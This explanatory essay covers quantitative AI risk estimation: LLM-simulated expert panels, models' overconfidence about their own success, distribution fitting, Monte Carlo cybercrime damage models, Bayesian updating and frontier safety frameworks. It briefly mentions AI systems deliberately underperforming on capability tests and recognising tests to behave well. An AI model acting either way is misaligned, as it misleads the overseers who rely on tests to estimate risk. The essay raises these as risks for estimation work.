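A developer can also have a language model play each member of an expert panel. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave the same model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts followed the Delphi method, and another instance of the model summarised their answers and reasons between rounds. The ransomware study had taken nine human experts weeks or months. Repeating it with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost \$11, while repeating it with Claude Opus 4.1 cost \$76.

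To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and had a panel of simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' rates in a single round of answers. Across three benchmarks, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. The experts' plausible ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

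They also compared the panels with human experts in three studies:

- **Malware.** In Murray and colleagues' pilot study, the two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of the more pessimistic group on average, and Opus 4.1's within 12.8.
- **Ransomware.** The simulated panels gave similar probabilities to the human experts but sometimes very different numbers of attackers. For the most capable AI, the median number of criminal groups was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.
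- **Ice sheets.** For sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. By 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement was best near known figures and worst where the experts had to extrapolate furthest, as they must for rare failures. The human experts may also be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

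Five experts simulated by one model provide much less independent judgement than five people, because they share the model's knowledge and mistakes. In the ransomware study, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the discussion, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A developer who used the spread of one panel's final answers as the measure of uncertainty would get an interval that is far too narrow.

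Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. One ransomware question asked for the average ransom. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is \$550,000. The human experts correctly started from \$550,000. In both panels of simulated experts, which used models from two companies, four of the five experts mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from \$165,000.

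Discussion then made the Opus panel's answers worse. The only Opus expert that had read the question correctly cut its answer from \$575,000 to \$275,000 because it was unusually high. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its answer and explained the others' mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first answer was within 6% of \$550,000. A developer should therefore read the reasons given for outlying answers before averaging, and ask the question in more than one wording.

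### Models' predictions of their own failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated how often it would succeed. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task.

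AI agents can be overconfident even about work they have already finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after they had done a task. In the worst case, Gemini predicted a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded only 22% of the time. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

Later models have the same bias. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

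Past results may be a better basis for estimates than self-assessment. Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures, though others did not. Lorenz and Fritz's panels erred by only about five points when they could see how other agents had performed. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates were no longer useful on two of the three benchmarks. The studies used different tasks, so their error sizes aren't directly comparable.

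All these figures concern tasks that models often fail. An error of 13 percentage points matters when a model predicts a 60% success rate, but it makes a prediction of one failure in 100,000 meaningless. To check such a prediction with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. Those tests would bound the failure rate without the model's prediction.

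## From quantiles to a risk estimate and a decision

A developer usually has only a few quantiles, whether they come from tests, experts or a language model. A decision about release can depend on other parts of the distribution, so she has to estimate those too.

### A full distribution from three quantiles

Suppose the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a system's failure rate are $10^{-11}$, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ per request. They express uncertainty about one fixed rate. Because they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, a log-normal distribution fits them, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation is

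$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(q_{95}/q_{50})}{1.645} = \frac{\ln 100}{1.645} = 2.80.$$

The median and the 95th percentile determine the whole curve, so the 5th percentile is a check. If the 5th percentile didn't fit the curve, the developer would need a family of distributions that allows skew on the logarithmic scale.

Other curves pass through the same three points. The log-logistic distribution looks much like the log-normal but has a heavier tail.

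| | Log-normal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | $10^{-11}$, $10^{-9}$, $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-11}$, $10^{-9}$, $10^{-7}$ |
| 99th percentile | $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 99.9th percentile | $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mean | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 million requests | 28% | 27% |

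The 99.9th percentiles differ by a factor of nine and the means by a factor of almost 100, although the expert's answers don't distinguish between the two curves. (The log-logistic mean is finite only because a failure rate cannot exceed 1.) The chance of at least one failure hardly differs between the curves, because it depends mostly on the part of the distribution that the three quantiles determine.

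A distribution family can also make the tail too thin. Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. It has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$, a maximum $b$ and a mean of $(a+4m+b)/6$. If the minimum is zero or more, the 99.9th percentile of a PERT distribution is never more than about 1.7 times its 95th. For the log-normal above, the ratio is 57. PERT is therefore a poor choice for a quantity that could span several orders of magnitude, such as the damage from an attack.

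### The chance of at least one failure

The developer expects 100 million requests and wants to know how likely the system is to fail at least once. If she knew the failure rate $r$, the answer would be $1-(1-r)^n$, or about $1-e^{-nr}$. She has a log-normal distribution for $r$ instead, and there are three tempting ways to use it:

- Using the median, $10^{-9}$, gives $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%.
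- Using the mean, which is 50 times the median, gives $1-e^{-5.0}$, or over 99%.
- Working out the chance for every possible rate and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each rate is, gives 28%.

Only the last figure is correct, given her uncertainty. The median gives too low a figure because it leaves out the 21% chance that the rate is above $10^{-8}$, in which case a failure is more likely than not. The mean gives too high a figure because 88% of it comes from rates above the 95th percentile. At those rates the system would fail many times, which raises the average number of failures but can't raise the chance of at least one failure above 100%.

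The mean gives the correct expected number of failures, 5.0, even though there is a 72% chance that there will be none.

### Simulating a chain of factors

Most risk estimates combine several uncertain numbers, which makes the average hard to calculate exactly. Monte Carlo simulation approximates it using random draws. In the example, a computer would draw a failure rate from the log-normal distribution, calculate the chance of a failure at that rate, repeat both steps many times and average the results.

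Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI built nine such models of AI-assisted cybercrime. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies factors like those in the ransomware study, including the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

They break the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an attack needs every step, the model multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded. If either of two independent routes would do, the chance is $p_A + p_B - p_A p_B$. Three of the steps in a ransomware attack on a small company, without AI, looked like this in their methodology paper:

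| Step | 5th percentile | Best guess | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting confidential files | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The best guesses multiply to 32%.

Each expert estimate assumes that a given task from Cybench or BountyBench is the hardest the AI can solve. The user enters the hardest task a system can solve, and the model uses the matching estimates. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the annual damage. This amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities, and it keeps a pessimist's high estimates together in the same run.

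In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. The uncertainty generally grew with the AI's capability. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' answers gave a distribution so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Human experts had assessed only the small-company scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts for the other eight. Its explanation was that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But its intervals also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI. A shorter upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so some of the apparent fall in risk was an artefact of the intervals' shape.

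The experts' limits describe only average values, so the spread in these results leaves out how much damage varies from year to year. To include that variation, a simulation needs an outer loop that draws the uncertain factors and an inner loop that simulates what happens in a year with those factors. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but use a single loop to keep the model simple.

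### Why 95th percentiles must not be multiplied

When the factors are independent, multiplying their 95th percentiles instead of running the simulation greatly overstates the 95th percentile of the risk, because the factors are unlikely to all be high at once.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the annual loss from failures and is now as unsure of the number of requests and the cost of a failure as she is of the failure rate.

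| Factor | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Failure rate | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Average loss per failure | \$10,000 | \$1 million |
| Product of the column | \$1,000 | \$1 billion |

If all three factors are independent and log-normal, \$1,000 is the correct median. But the variances of their logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt3$ times that of one logarithm, not three times. The 95th percentile is therefore $\$1{,}000 \times 100^{\sqrt3}$, or \$2.9 million. The \$1 billion figure is 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile.

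If the factors are independent, we can multiply their means. The mean annual loss here is \$128 million, which is above the 99th percentile. Half of that mean comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about one in 1.6 million. A simulation with 10,000 runs would almost certainly include none of them, and its estimate would usually be less than half the true mean.

### Factors that rise together

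The calculation changes if the factors share a cause. For example, a more capable system might attract more users and handle more valuable work, so that both the number of requests and the loss per failure are high. The table shows how the result changes when every pair of factors has the same correlation on the logarithmic scale.

| Correlation | 95th percentile of annual loss | Chance of losing more than \$1 billion |
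|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$2.9 million | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | \$79 million | 2.2% |
| 1 | \$1 billion | 5% |

The median stays at \$1,000 throughout, so a developer who checked only the middle of the distribution wouldn't notice the difference. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean rises to \$16 trillion because the model includes losses that no one would consider possible. The developer should cap the loss at a credible maximum before relying on any mean from such a model.

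Dependence also matters for chains of steps. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If half of all attackers are skilled enough to complete every step and the rest can complete none, each step still succeeds half the time across all attackers, but the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. This avoids wrongly treating the steps as independent, provided the experts' estimates do assume that earlier success.

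Their models still omit some links between factors. For example, they treat an attack's success rate and the number of attackers as unrelated, although an attack that succeeds more often should attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues also point out that all their results rely on accurate tests of AI capabilities. If testers fail to draw out what a system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every scenario will understate the risk at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor in the model if it were estimated explicitly.

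### Combining judgement with test results

Expert judgement and test results can both inform the same estimate. In Bayesian updating, the developer starts with a distribution for the failure rate (the prior) and multiplies the density at each rate by the probability that this rate would have produced her test results. After $n$ tests with $x$ failures,

$$\text{updated density at } r \;\propto\; \text{prior density at } r \times r^x(1-r)^{n-x}.$$

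The calculation is easiest with a beta distribution as the prior. If the prior has parameters $a$ and $b$, then after $x$ failures in $n$ tests the updated distribution is a beta with parameters $a+x$ and $b+n-x$, so the prior acts like $a+b$ earlier tests with $a$ failures. For example, a prior with parameters 1 and 9,999 has a mean of 1 in 10,000. After two failures in 40,000 tests, the updated mean is 3 in 50,000.

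The log-normal prior from the running example has no such shortcut, but a computer can do the calculation numerically. The table shows the result when every test succeeds.

| Tests without a failure | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of a failure in the next 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| 1 million | $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 27% |
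| 10 million | $0.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 22% |
| 100 million | $0.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 11% |

Tests without failures mainly rule out the highest failure rates. Ten million such tests cut the mean by a factor of more than eight but barely move the median. A single failure in those 10 million tests would bring the mean back up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

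The prior still has a lot of influence. Ten million clean tests alone give a 95% upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, ten times the updated 95th percentile. If the experts were overconfident, the lower figure is unjustified.

The update also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests are uninformative, perhaps because the model recognises them and behaves well. After 100 million clean tests, the mean would then be $8 \times 10^{-9}$ instead of $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, and further testing could hardly reduce it. She would then learn more by checking whether the model can recognise the tests.

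### The mean, a high quantile or the tail mean

Suppose the developer can release the new system from the running example or keep an old one. The old system has such a long record that she knows its failure rate, $6 \times 10^{-8}$, almost exactly.

| Measure | New system | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | New |
| 95th percentile | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | Old |
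| Tail mean beyond the 95th percentile | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | Old |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 million requests | 28% | 99.8% | New |

The mean is the natural choice if each failure does about as much harm as any other and the developer can tolerate a bad year. She would expect 5.0 failures from the new system and 6 from the old one. The tail mean is more relevant if a long run of failures would do much more damage than the same number spread out. In the worst 5% of cases, the new system would fail 88 times on average. If the first failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, only the chance of any failure matters. The new system is far better on that measure, but its 28% chance of catastrophe would be a reason to release neither.

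The developer can also trust the 95th percentile more than the mean or the tail mean, because she asked for it directly, while the other two depend on the shape she assumed beyond it. With the log-logistic curve, the new system's mean would be about 80 times the old one's, which would reverse her choice. She should try at least two families of curves and, if they lead to different choices, run more tests before deciding. Under the log-normal curve, ten million clean tests would make the new system better than the old one on both the mean and the 95th percentile.

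A limit on a high quantile doesn't restrict how bad the outcomes above it can be. A system with a 4% chance of a disastrous flaw can pass any limit on its 95th percentile, because the flaw lies entirely in the top 5%. If a regulator applied such a limit to 50 of these systems, all could pass, and there would be an 87% chance that at least one had the flaw, assuming the flaws were independent. A limit on the tail mean would catch this risk, provided the distribution included the 4% chance.

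### What frameworks and official guidance ask for

Aviation has an explicit numerical limit. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The unit matters as much as the number, because one failure per billion requests would have meant two or three failures a day at ChatGPT's message volume in June 2025.

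AI companies' safety frameworks contained nothing comparable when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from high-risk industries, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

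Some companies did define severity. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's framework sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or \$1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But a risk limit must also state how likely such harm is allowed to be. OpenAI's definition doesn't, so it is compatible with both a 1% annual chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

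Numerical limits on capabilities and safeguards were also rare. One exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which is met when a generational advance takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk models and helped develop the criteria, so the low scores they gave partly reflect their own view of what a framework should contain. They assessed companies' written commitments, not their practices, and their December 2025 report doesn't cover later revisions. The absence of any stated probability is easier to verify than the scores and doesn't depend on how they weighted the criteria.

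*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the European Union's AI Act. Following the code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs in *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, use words such as "unlikely" and "high", or give the risk a single rating such as "moderate".

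The code requires each company to define measurable risk tiers, based on what its models can do, and to justify why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk itself. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Each company must also forecast when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and can give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

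The most useful requirement for tail estimates is the safety margin. Samwald and colleagues say it should allow for uncertainty, including the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company could meet this requirement by keeping a record of its forecasts. For example, if the true worst-query risk had been more than ten times the forecast in one case out of ten, the company could multiply each new forecast by at least ten before comparing it with the limit. The code doesn't require a particular calculation, so a company could also satisfy it with a general statement that its margin is adequate.

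### Numbers and false precision

The main argument for numerical estimates is that they can be proven wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime. If the damage then stays level, the researchers know they need to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. With numbers, experts can also see exactly where they disagree, and a company can estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which it can't do if it only checks whether an AI model has passed a capability threshold.

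The objection is that a number looks like a measurement even when it is mostly guesswork. The cybercrime models are an example. Notes beside the estimates for the three ransomware steps warn that the source material is weak, simulated experts supplied most of the estimates of AI's effects, and the models leave out how defenders would respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but once a figure such as "\$128 million a year" is in a report, readers may forget that advice. A company could also easily choose assumptions that bring its estimate under a limit, as the two curves in the running example show.

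One reply is that someone who calls a risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about the tail, but has left them unstated, so nobody can check them. Another is to publish the whole distribution instead of a single figure. This helps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the shape of the distribution may also be a guess.

Wide bands are a compromise. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that places likelihood and severity in bands spanning orders of magnitude. Such bands suit the accuracy of most tail estimates better than two significant figures do. They still need numerical edges so that people can test them against events.

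I think the objection applies most strongly to using an exact figure as a pass mark, and much less to using numbers to compare options. If a safeguard halves the chance of success at one necessary step of an attack and changes nothing else, it halves the expected damage, even if the estimate of that damage is ten times too high. To use a pass mark, the developer should show that the system stays under the limit with every plausible curve and correlation. In the running example, she could defend "roughly one in four" as the chance of a failure, but she couldn't defend a figure for the mean failure rate.
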